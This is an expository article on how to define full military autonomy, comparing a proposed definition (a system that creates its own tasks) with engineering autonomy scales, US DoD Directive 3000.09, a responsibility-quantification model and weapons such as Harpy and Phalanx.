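# Defining full military autonomy as a system that creates its own tasks

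## The proposed definition and the terms it uses

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon, vehicle or computer program to do military work without a person directing each step. Armed forces have used limited forms of it for more than seventy years, in torpedoes and missiles that steer themselves after a crew fires them. The disputed case today is the autonomous weapon system, which the US Department of Defense defines, in nearly these words, as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engineers, officers and diplomats often rank such systems on scales that run up to "full autonomy", but they disagree about what should count as full autonomy.

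One proposed definition sets the highest level of military autonomy as a system that creates its own tasks with negligible human influence, where people decide only whether to build it. Such a system would have far more autonomy than a weapon that picks its own targets. A task is a result the system is to bring about, at any level from a whole campaign to a single shot.

### Three conditions in one sentence

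The definition has three conditions, which concern tasks, influence and building. A system can meet one without meeting the others. No one steers a landmine after it is laid, but it doesn't create tasks. A program that drafted its own campaigns for a general staff to accept or reject would create tasks, but humans would have plenty of influence over it.

Engineering and computer science have conditions similar to the task condition. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that Zeigler published in 1990. At the lowest level, a system achieves set objectives; at the middle level, it adapts to changes in its environment; and at the highest level, it develops its own objectives. The paper reserves "fully autonomous" for highest-level systems that also lack responsible human oversight. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model, draws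 a similar boundary in its scale for AI research work. At level 4, the AI plans and executes within objectives that people define, and at level 5, it also identifies the research objectives.

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) goes further and calls a system autonomous only if it can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely runs without a person is "automated", so a missile homing on a ship is automated, however sophisticated its seeker. The German research institute bidt, in *Autonomous systems*, points out that this contradicts several other definitions, in which people set the goals beforehand. It also asks how a system's "own" goal relates to the human motive for developing the system, a question that applies to every machine because people build each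 one for a reason.

The definition needs a way to measure "negligible" influence, and the time people spend interacting with the system is an obvious but poor one. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) reproduces a US government scale whose top level has human interaction "approaching zero", while people at the level below interact with the system for 6 to 35 percent of the time. Measured by time, an officer who spends ten seconds entering an order for a month-long patrol would have almost no influence, even though the order determines the patrol's purpose.

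The building condition is the strictest because it rules out any human decision to put the system into service, switch it on or send it anywhere. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, writing with the International Committee of the Red Cross, held that autonomy "will never completely displace humans from decision making". They saw a danger that a human decision to use force would be distant from its consequences in time, space and understanding. If they are right, no system will ever meet the building condition. The condition is also unclear, since nobody decides to build a machine without deciding what sort of machine to build. If building includes choosing the sensors, weapons and training, people have still shaped the system heavily. If it excludes those choices, the condition describes a decision that no engineer or ministry could make.

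### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons uses a different vocabulary. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban, a weapon with a human *in the loop* can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon acts under an operator who can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects targets and delivers force without human input or interaction. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) still uses these categories.

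These terms overlap, and their meanings vary by source. Human Rights Watch treated a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. Five months later, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School clinic IHRC (2013) compared these terms with those in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. They found that the directive's "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons under human supervision, which campaigners would describe as having a human on the loop.

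People also draw the loop in different places. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, as an example. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar and calculates how to intercept. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to release the missile, but not if it covers only the interception.

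In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, suggests dropping the word "loop" because it implies continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. Horowitz prefers to speak of human judgment before the use of force. The objection is fair for missiles, but the loop terms also cover whether anyone can stop the weapon after launch, which "judgment" leaves out.

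Being out of the loop is a much weaker property than the proposed definition requires, because it concerns a single attack or function. A person may be out of the loop for the last minute of a missile's flight after choosing everything that led up to it.

### Three dimensions of autonomy

The analyst Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, traced much of the confusion to the use of one word for three independent things:

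- which task or decision the machine performs;
- what relation it has to a human controller, which is where the loop terms belong;
- how complex the machine is, from a tripwire to a learning robot.

A toaster and a landmine are both simple and both run with the human out of the loop, but they perform different tasks. A chess computer is far more complex than either and may still do nothing except play chess. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), which set out the same scheme for delegates in Geneva, treats the task as the most important dimension. A self-driving car might choose its own route, but a human presumably still chooses the destination.

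Scharre concluded that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term, because autonomy does not increase along a single line and no machine will perform every military task. The proposed definition partly avoids this objection by specifying one function, creating tasks, and requiring that people have negligible influence. But it doesn't address complexity, so a crude program that generated missions at random might qualify while a brilliant one under orders would not, which is an odd result for a definition of the highest level of autonomy.

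Another of Scharre's reasons for doubt was that even a system cut off from all communications would operate within bounds, since people would still deploy it, set its parameters and choose its mission. This is a forecast about how armed forces will behave, so it could prove wrong. If it is right, no system will qualify for the proposed tier.

### The chain of human decisions

The proposed definition removes decisions that people can make during a weapon's life. A UK government statement on accountability covers some of these decisions: concept, early development, assessment of legal use, acceptance into service and the decision to deploy. Campaigners concentrate on later decisions. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* lists factors widely thought necessary for meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power over a weapon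 to answer for its attacks. These factors include control over how long and how widely a system operates, and an understanding of the target profiles that trigger it to apply force.

Together, these concerns give a chain of eight decisions: to build the system, field it, activate it, assign it a task, limit its area and time of operation, select a target, engage it, and stop. In a hypothetical case from Horowitz, humans make only some of these decisions. A commander authorises force, and an operator launches a missile where communications do not work. The missile turns on a seeker, finds a target with a computer vision algorithm and attacks it, and nobody can overrule it after launch.

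| Decision | Horowitz's missile | A system meeting the proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Build | People | People |
| Field | People, after testing | No person |
| Activate | The operator, by launching | No person |
| Assign a task | The commander | The system |
| Limit area and time | The operator, through the place and moment of launch | No person |
| Select a target | The missile's seeker | The system |
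| Engage | The missile | The system |
| Stop | Nobody | No person |

People do not always make these decisions in this order, and they can make some of them early. For example, programmers who write a target profile make part of the selection in advance, for a whole class of objects. Not every use of a weapon requires the same decisions, either. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules, under which the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task determine the kind of human control that the law should require for each use. They distinguish five types of shared control, ordered from most to least human control. Under their approach, the same weapon might need a human decision to engage in one setting but not in another.

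The table also shows two very different uses of "autonomous". An ordinary autonomous weapon system has no human at the links where it selects and engages a target, while a system that meets the proposed definition has no human at any link after the first.

### Where tasks come from, and when people have influence

A machine can create a task in two different senses. Suppose a commander orders a drone to protect a convoy. The drone's software works out that a bridge ahead is a likely ambush site and schedules a flight to inspect it. The inspection is a *derived task*, a step towards a goal that a person supplied. If the drone left the convoy to survey a distant port, for no purpose that any person had given it, the survey would be an *original task*.

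Military technology is moving toward derived tasks. The Future of Life Institute quotes the researcher Heather Roff on the need for weapons to adapt and change plans while deployed, which means tasking them with "more things and vaguer tasks". Derived tasks also fit official thinking. In the US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intention of commanders and operators. Derived tasks can do that, but original tasks serve no such intention, and it is hard to see why a commander would want them.

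Derived tasks become harder to distinguish from original ones as orders become vaguer. Under an instruction such as "keep the region secure", surveying the port looks like a derived task, and so would almost anything else. The proposed definition does not specify which kind of task it means. It covers any capable planner that people leave alone for long enough if derived tasks count, but far fewer systems if only original tasks do.

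"Influence" divides in a similar way. *Design-time influence* is what people settle before use, through objectives, training, rules and limits. For example, engineers might program a drone never to cross a certain river. *Run-time influence* is what people can still change once the system is operating, as when an operator orders the drone home. People may have a great deal of one kind of influence over a system and none of the other. In its *Letter to the UK government*, the campaign group Article 36 raised a related concern, that British thinking about human control might focus disproportionately on the early stages of research and development.

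Both readings of "negligible human influence" are awkward for the proposed definition. If the phrase refers only to run time, many simple weapons, including landmines, satisfy that part of the definition. If it also covers design time, no machine designed by people is likely to satisfy it.

### What a good definition has to do

A definition of the top tier should separate systems in a way that helps somebody make a decision, and an outsider should be able to apply it. Its wording should also leave open whether such systems exist and whether they are lawful. This last requirement draws on *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026).

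An outsider would struggle to tell whether a system created its own task. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) notes that existing scales model systems at design time, and its title points to observable behaviour as the alternative. Behaviour, however, is weak evidence of where a task came from. An inspector who watches a drone circle a port can perhaps establish that nobody is steering it, but would need the orders, the software and probably the training records to find out whether the flight serves an order from last month. The CNAS presentation warned that countries are unlikely to share their algorithms with one another.

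A definition can be good even if it describes an empty category, one to which no existing or planned system belongs. People could define a moon landing before anyone had made one. In *ZGCM-1*, the developers rated the tasks in their own workflow from level 2 to level 4 and placed none at level 5, but that does not discredit level 5. A definition is flawed when its wording guarantees that the category will be empty, or when someone chooses the wording for that reason.

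That temptation exists because governments and campaigners attach rules and promises to the highest level of autonomy. Human Rights Watch asked states to prohibit the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". In 2018, China supported a ban on using such weapons but not on developing or producing them (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Lundgren and Wood observe that a very strict British definition, since replaced, made it easy to disclaim autonomous weapons. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook quotes a complaint by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz that some people were calling for bans before anyone had agreed on what the category covered, so the definitions became "tied up in debates over the technology itself".

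Two states could sign the same ban on fully autonomous weapons and accept quite different duties. A state that followed Human Rights Watch's usage would give up even supervised weapons if the supervision was only nominal. A state that used the proposed definition could keep any weapon that a person still fields, switches on or sends on a mission.

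## The highest levels on engineering scales of autonomy

Engineers ranked machines by autonomy decades before diplomats began debating fully autonomous weapons. Their scales often run from 0 to 5 or from 1 to 10, and the highest level usually stands for full autonomy. On most scales, a machine reaches that level by doing an assigned job without help. Only a few also require it to choose the job, as the proposed definition does.

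### Undersea arms and aircraft

Many later scales build on the ten levels in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on vehicles and mechanical arms that people control remotely underwater. MIT researchers were then working on an arm that an operator could teach to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. The operator could then start the whole routine by pressing one button. The levels describe how a person and a computer might divide such a job.

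The levels exist in more than one version. In the 1978 list, as the construction wiki Designing Buildings paraphrases it, the operator at level 1 does the task and turns it over to the computer to implement. Williams (2015), in *Defining Autonomy in Systems*, a chapter of a NATO book for defence policymakers, prints a later version in which the computer at level 1 offers no assistance. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7, the computer acts and then informs the human. At level 10, "the computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human."

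The lower levels suggest a narrower meaning of "everything" than the literal one, which would include choosing the task. They concern who lists the options, who picks one, who carries it out and who hears about it afterwards, all within an existing task. Level 10 removes the human's influence while the system runs but does not specify where the task comes from.

The US Office of Naval Research has a six-level scale that is clearer about whether a fully autonomous system creates its own tasks. A "fully autonomous" system at level 6 needs "no human intervention to perform any of its designed activities" in any conditions its designers planned for, but the activities themselves are given. Oddly, the scale mentions initiative only at lower levels. A level 4 system cannot start behaviours outside its current directed tasks, while at level 5 both the human and the system can start behaviours in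 response to sensor data.

The US Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels, which the engineer Clough published in 2002, rank uncrewed aircraft from 0 (remotely piloted) to 10 (fully autonomous). They describe how an aircraft at each level observes, orients, decides and acts, the four steps of a decision-making model called the OODA loop. A level 10 aircraft is "cognizant of all within battlespace", "coordinates as necessary", is "capable of total independence" and "requires little guidance to do job".

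The levels below are more informative about tasks. At every level from 3 to 9, the "orient" column includes something that people assign: a tactical plan at levels 3 and 4, tactical goals for a group of aircraft at levels 6 and 7, and strategic goals at levels 8 and 9. The example at level 8 is an order to "go SCUD hunting", a reference to the Soviet-designed missile. At level 9, people still assign the group's strategic goal, but each aircraft determines its own tactical goal and chooses its tactical targets. Those are derived tasks, and the orders they are derived from become vaguer as the level rises.

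The description of level 10 no longer includes an assigned goal, though "to do job" implies that somebody still supplies one. The wording is also inconsistent, because a level 10 aircraft needs "little guidance" while a group at level 9 already needs "no supervisory assistance". It would be unwise to base a legal definition on this wording.

In 2004, an industry group advising NATO defined four levels of autonomy. A machine at the highest level can learn and rewrite the rules that govern its behaviour, but only within a set of rules that it can't change. This level therefore requires influence at the design stage, which the broad reading of the proposed definition would exclude.

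### ALFUS and the cost of a single number

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to avoid a simple ladder. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), defines a system's autonomy as its ability to achieve its mission goals, and scores it on three axes:

- mission complexity, or how demanding the mission is;
- environmental difficulty, or how hard the surroundings are to work in;
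- human independence, or how little the system relies on people.

Assessors break the mission into sub-tasks and score each one on all three axes. They then take weighted averages of the scores, step by step, until they have a result for the whole mission. Because the assessment starts with an existing mission, the highest score goes to a system that carries out very complex missions in very difficult surroundings with very little human help, and none of the axes measures who chose the mission.

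Averaging also hides differences that matter. Suppose a drone flies a simple route over empty desert unsupervised, and scores 2 for complexity, 2 for difficulty and 8 for independence. A rescue robot searches a collapsed building while an operator guides it closely, and scores 5, 5 and 2. With equal weights, both average 4. If the assessors count independence three times as heavily as the other axes, the drone rises to 5.6 and the robot falls to 3.2, though neither machine has changed. Someone worried about human control would want to see the independence score by itself, which is not possible when only the average is reported.

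A NASA scale by Proud and colleagues (2003) has a similar difficulty. It has eight levels for each of the four OODA steps, which allows 4,096 profiles. A spacecraft might be at level 8 for the "act" step, where the computer executes automatically and allows no human interaction, but at level 2 for gathering information. Williams observes that it is unclear what to do when the levels differ in this way.

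### Cars, spacecraft and AI agents

The best-known scale is the one for cars, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise its Level 5 as a vehicle that "performs all driving functions under all conditions with no driver needed". A Level 4 vehicle does the same, but only under specific conditions. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 therefore expands where and when the car can drive. The passenger still chooses the destination, as in the example of an autonomous car in Molina's *What Is an Intelligent System?* (2026).

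Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, modeled their levels on those for cars and aircraft so that lawmakers and the public would find them familiar, but their highest level requires more autonomy. At Level 4, a spacecraft works with controllers on the ground to develop the parameters of new missions. At Level 5, it "develops and executes its own mission parameters" and plans how to carry them out, while ground staff check on it occasionally.

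This is the closest any of these vehicle scales comes to the proposed definition, but people still have a role. Ground controllers keep oversight, and Baker and Phillips expect an autonomous system to develop its tasks "within given constraints, boundaries, and authority". An Earth-observation satellite at Level 5 might decide to photograph a flooded valley that nobody had mentioned. Taking the photograph would still be a derived task, because people launched the satellite to observe the Earth.

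Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy and goal complexity as separate dimensions of AI agents, programs that pursue goals over many steps. Each dimension has six grades. Full autonomy, A.5, is defined as "The AI system is able to perform all tasks without oversight or control." Setting goals comes under goal complexity. At its highest grade, GC.5, the agent can also "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way and interpret underspecified ...". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, makes the same separation. It defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance and treats forming objectives as part of goal-directed behaviour.

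The proposed definition requires both A.5 and GC.5, which is one corner of a grid with 36 cells. Because the two scales are separate, an agent could be at A.5 with a single simple goal, much like a landmine, or at GC.5 under constant supervision. Of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded, Waymo's self-driving car came closest to that corner, at A.4 and GC.4. The others were the Go program AlphaGo and two language models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those grades are from early 2025, and agents have since become far better at generating tasks.

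| Scale and highest level | Key wording | Must the machine set its own tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, level 10 (later version) | "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human" | Not stated; the lower levels assume a given task |
| US Navy, level 6 | "no human intervention to perform any of its designed activities" | No |
| US Air Force (Clough), level 10 | "capable of total independence"; "requires little guidance to do job" | Not stated; "job" suggests a given task |
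| ALFUS, highest score | Ability to achieve mission goals, on three axes | No |
| SAE, Level 5 | All driving, in all conditions, with no driver | No |
| Baker and Phillips, Level 5 | "develops and executes its own mission parameters" | Yes, within given authority |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.5 | "all tasks without oversight or control" | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, GC.5 | "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way" | Yes, but this is a grade of goal complexity |

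Zeigler's 1990 scale and the ZGCM-1 scale for AI research also put self-set objectives at the top, so the proposed definition has precedents. But it departs from usual practice in vehicle engineering. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes autonomous systems that devise several courses of action and pick one to achieve "the objectives prescribed" to them.

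Molina likewise assumes that a user defines the tasks, but adds that the user may be another machine. This makes it hard to test where tasks come from, because the answer depends on what counts as "the system". If a planning program sends a drone to inspect a bridge, the drone is doing a task it was given, but the program and the drone together have created one. Williams points out that defence planners usually define the system broadly, to include controllers and networks as well as the aircraft. A system defined this way cannot be completely autonomous, since some of its parts are people. A higher level of autonomy just moves control from one part of the system to another.

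### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and concluded that they did not help people design autonomous systems. In its view, the studies directed too much attention to the computer and to defining autonomy, and too little to how computers and operators work together.

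The task force also argued that a system can be at several levels at once. A surveillance drone may hold its course unaided while an analyst chooses everything it photographs, so no single level describes both the flying and the choosing. The task force recommended a framework in which designers decide which mental work goes to the human and which to the computer, separately for each phase of a mission and each echelon of command, and state the trade-offs. According to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, Bradshaw and colleagues held in 2013 that discrete levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst.

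Unlike designers, regulators have to decide which systems need a test, a licence or a ban, so they need thresholds. Williams accepts that simple scales are too vague for engineering, but thinks they give policymakers a reasonable grasp of autonomy and fit easily into rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, a regulator may apply the same standards to very different agents, and so burden harmless ones or miss dangerous ones. They suggest periodic review for an agent at A.1, and continuous monitoring for an agent at A.4, with a means of overriding it.

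*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Its five levels are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A certificate could allow an agent to act with a user's approval but not with the user only watching. This avoids some of the vagueness of "full autonomy", although the user could be an observer whether the agent follows detailed instructions or sets its own goals.

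The need for thresholds doesn't fully answer the Defense Science Board's objection. A regulator who sets a limit at level 4 must still say which function the limit applies to. That is manageable for cars, where the function is driving, but much harder for a weapon that navigates, searches, identifies and fires. A threshold also separates systems only if some fall on each side of it, and most of the practical rules above apply well below the top level. The top level is more useful as a limit that nobody should cross. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use their top level, A.5, in roughly this way. They consider it undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its abilities are well aligned and significantly limited.

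### Attempts to measure human influence

None of these levels defines how little influence counts as "negligible". Levels on a simple scale are ranked but have no unit of measurement, so level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3, and nobody can subtract the human contribution from either.

Some researchers have tried to measure autonomy as a quantity. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* lists several attempts, including one that Meakin published in 2021. Roughly, Meakin's measure is the number of changes in the system's surroundings minus the number of times a supervisor interacted with the system, all divided by the number of changes. With 1,000 changes and 10 interactions, the system is 99 percent independent. As with interaction time, one of those ten interactions might be the order that set the whole mission. The existing measures also require the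 assessor to know the system's goals and capabilities.

The paper's own proposal, a theoretical outline, requires only observing the vehicle. An observer records its actions as a string of symbols and counts the edits needed to turn that string into the one a human would produce. This count gives a score, which corresponds to a level from 1 to 5. The score measures how far the vehicle's behaviour departs from human behaviour, so a remotely piloted car with an erratic pilot might get a high score, while a machine that drove exactly as people do would get a low one even if nobody had influenced it for a year.

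### Douer and Meyer's responsibility model

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) is the most direct attempt to measure a human's contribution to an outcome. It distinguishes role responsibility, meaning the duties an organisation gives an operator, from causal responsibility, which is how much the operator's actions contribute to what happens. An officer may have the duty to approve every strike and still contribute very little if everything the officer knows about the target comes from the machine.

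Their model uses entropy, which in information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. In its simplest form, the human share of responsibility for an outcome Z is:

**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

Y stands for what the automated part of the system perceives and recommends. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows Y, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The human share is 0 if the machine's recommendation always determines the outcome, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the recommendation provides no information about the outcome.

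A weapon might recommend attacking half of the objects it detects and sparing the other half. If an operator makes the final decision and overrides both kinds of recommendation equally often, attacks still make up half of all outcomes, so H(Z) is exactly 1 bit. The human share then depends only on how often the operator overrides the weapon. If the operator overrides one recommendation in ten, H(Z | Y) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits.

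| Share of recommendations that the operator overrides | Human share, Resp(Z) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 percent |
| 1 in 100 | About 8 percent |
| 1 in 10 | About 47 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 100 percent |

A lawmaker could use such a figure to define "negligible", for instance as a share below 1 percent. The operator in this example could fall below that limit despite being in the loop for every attack. Douer and Meyer applied the model to a basic autonomous weapon that detects, classifies and engages targets with some human involvement, and similarly found that the human share was often low even when the human had major functions. They argue that policies that require a human in the loop or meaningful human control are therefore misleading as guides to design. Their result is calculated from given abilities of person and machine and does not record how operators behaved.

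The formula measures how unpredictable the human contribution is, whether or not the human shows any judgment. An operator who ignores the machine and decides by tossing a coin gets a share of 100 percent, because the machine's advice doesn't help predict the result. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets 0 percent, because anyone who knows the advice can predict the outcome.

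It also estimates responsibility in advance, averaging over many possible events. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an older measure for events that have already happened, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make one person's action decisive. If two of three officers must agree to a launch and all three do, one would have to switch to make another's vote decisive, so each officer's responsibility is 1/2. The older measure works once the choices are known, but a designer needs an estimate before anyone has made them.

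Douer and Meyer assume that the probabilities stay stable over time and that the analyst knows the characteristics of both the human and the machine. Both assumptions are reasonable for a missile defence battery that faces the same kinds of target every day, but they fit badly with a machine that creates its own tasks, since it might produce outcomes that the analyst never listed and so never assigned a probability.

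The more serious limit for the proposed definition is that the model covers only run-time influence. Suppose that engineers change the software in the example so that the weapon recommends attacking 100 of every 1,000 objects instead of 500, and that the operator always complies. The human share is 0 both before and after the change, even though the engineers' decision prevents 400 attacks per 1,000 objects. Everything the engineers chose in advance, from the sensors to the threshold for an attack, is part of Y, which the formula attributes to the machine.

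A landmine's victims set it off with no operator present, so it gets the same score as a system that invents its own campaigns. The formula could separate the two only if it had a term for the designer's influence. That influence is hardest to dismiss in a doomsday machine, which is built to retaliate without any further order.

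## Weapons that already choose their targets: Harpy and Phalanx

Some weapons have found and attacked targets by themselves since about 1980. They are a good test of the proposed definition because they meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system but only do jobs that people gave them. Two of the best known are Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, and Phalanx, a gun that defends warships.

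### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. The latest known public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system by whether the weapon selects its own targets once activated. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

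If a person selects the target, the weapon is only *semi-autonomous*, even if it tracks the target, times its own shots and homes in without help. The person can select a group of targets, but it must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An officer who sends a missile to find any tank of a certain model has therefore left the selection to the missile.

Autonomous weapons include *operator-supervised* ones, whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

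*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The phrase never appears in the policy, and the directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has told the UN that it left this standard vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

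Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for more input. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

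- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that DefenseScoop asked a Pentagon spokesperson more than once whether any autonomous weapon had gone through the review.

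In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) compared the 2023 text with the 2012 one, which he had helped draft. The standard of human judgment stayed the same. The new text added the limit on area to an existing limit on time, and it required a new review when an approved weapon changes substantially. It also stopped requiring supervised weapons to have people beside them, who could shut them down by hand, to qualify for the exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the revision did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the risks.

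The directive did not change in 2025. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has made the update, and no new text appears to be public.

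Some senators were already worried about the Pentagon's rewrite of its autonomous weapons policy. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Ruben Gallego warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that an adversary might trigger such incidents by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), that would put review requirements for autonomous weapons into law, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive, which is only internal policy, without Congress.

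### Harpy

Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and destroys itself in the attack. Israel has had it since the early 1990s.

Before launch, the crew sets the Harpy's route and search area, and the munition carries data on the kinds of radar it should look for. It flies to the area and circles while its receiver picks up radar signals. When a signal matches the data, the munition turns toward the source, dives and explodes at the antenna.

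Harpy's crew chooses a class of target and an area to search, and the munition selects the individual radar and the moment of attack. The crew may not know where the radars are, or whether there are any. This is the main difference from an ordinary anti-radar missile, which a pilot usually fires at a radar the aircraft has already detected. Harpy cannot judge what surrounds the antenna, so it would attack a radar beside a school just as it would one in an empty field.

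Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, calls Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the US definition. The qualifier is reasonable because the classification depends on how the crew uses Harpy. Under the directive, a homing weapon is semi-autonomous if operators plan the attack so that the target they selected is probably the only one its seeker will find. If a crew sent Harpy to destroy the only radar they knew of in a valley, the attack could count as semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if they sent Harpy to search a coastline for any radar of that type.

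### Phalanx

Phalanx is a fast-firing 20 mm gun with its own radars. It is a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past everything else. An anti-ship missile may be only seconds away by then, which is too little time for a sailor to study it and approve each burst. Once the crew switches the gun to automatic, it works through a fixed sequence:

1. A search radar detects an object near the ship.
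2. The computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could hit the ship.
3. If the object passes these tests, a second radar tracks it and the gun turns toward it.
4. The gun fires when the object comes within range. The radar follows both the object and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim.
5. The gun stops when the object no longer appears to be a threat, and the search continues.

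The crew can order a Phalanx to hold fire at any point, although a few seconds may not be enough to notice a mistake. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

Phalanx fits the definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Its normal use is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles. The 2023 changes extended the exemption to supervised weapons on uncrewed vessels. Scharre observes that the Pentagon could now, without special approval, put such a weapon on a ship with nobody aboard. An operator would still have to be able to stop it remotely.

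### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Harpy, searching an area | Phalanx, in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Build | People | People |
| Field | People | People |
| Activate | The crew, by launching it | The crew, by switching the mode |
| Assign a task | People: destroy radars of certain types | People: protect the ship from incoming threats |
| Limit area and time | The crew, through the route and search area; fuel also sets a limit | The crew, through the ship's position and the time spent in automatic mode |
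| Select a target | The munition | The gun's computer |
| Engage | The munition | The gun |
| Stop | Nobody, in the basic version | The crew |

People make the first five decisions for both weapons. They choose the place, the time and the class of target, and the machine finds a member of that class and attacks it. A person is also involved in the last step with Phalanx but not with Harpy, so Harpy is the more autonomous of the two, even though its software has less to compute.

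In the everyday sense, neither weapon creates a task. People assigned Harpy to destroy radars and Phalanx to protect the ship, and every attack either weapon makes is part of that job. Even the burst that hit the Missouri was a failed attempt to do the assigned job. The directive calls such an event an "unintended engagement", a term that covers force against anything that commanders or operators did not intend to attack.

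However, if a task can be as small as a single shot, "destroy this missile" is also a task, and Phalanx derived it on its own from the order to protect the ship. This is the simplest kind of derived task. If the definition of the top tier counted every derived task, a naval gun from 1980 would qualify as creating its own tasks. The gun would still fail the other two conditions, on influence and building, but the task condition would not help to exclude it. To be useful, the task condition must either require original tasks or exclude choosing a target from a class that people have already set.

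### Drones in Ukraine

Most drones in the war in Ukraine are far less independent than Harpy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper on military software, describes a typical strike by a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using video from its camera. The mission takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. If jamming cuts the radio link, most such drones crash or drift away.

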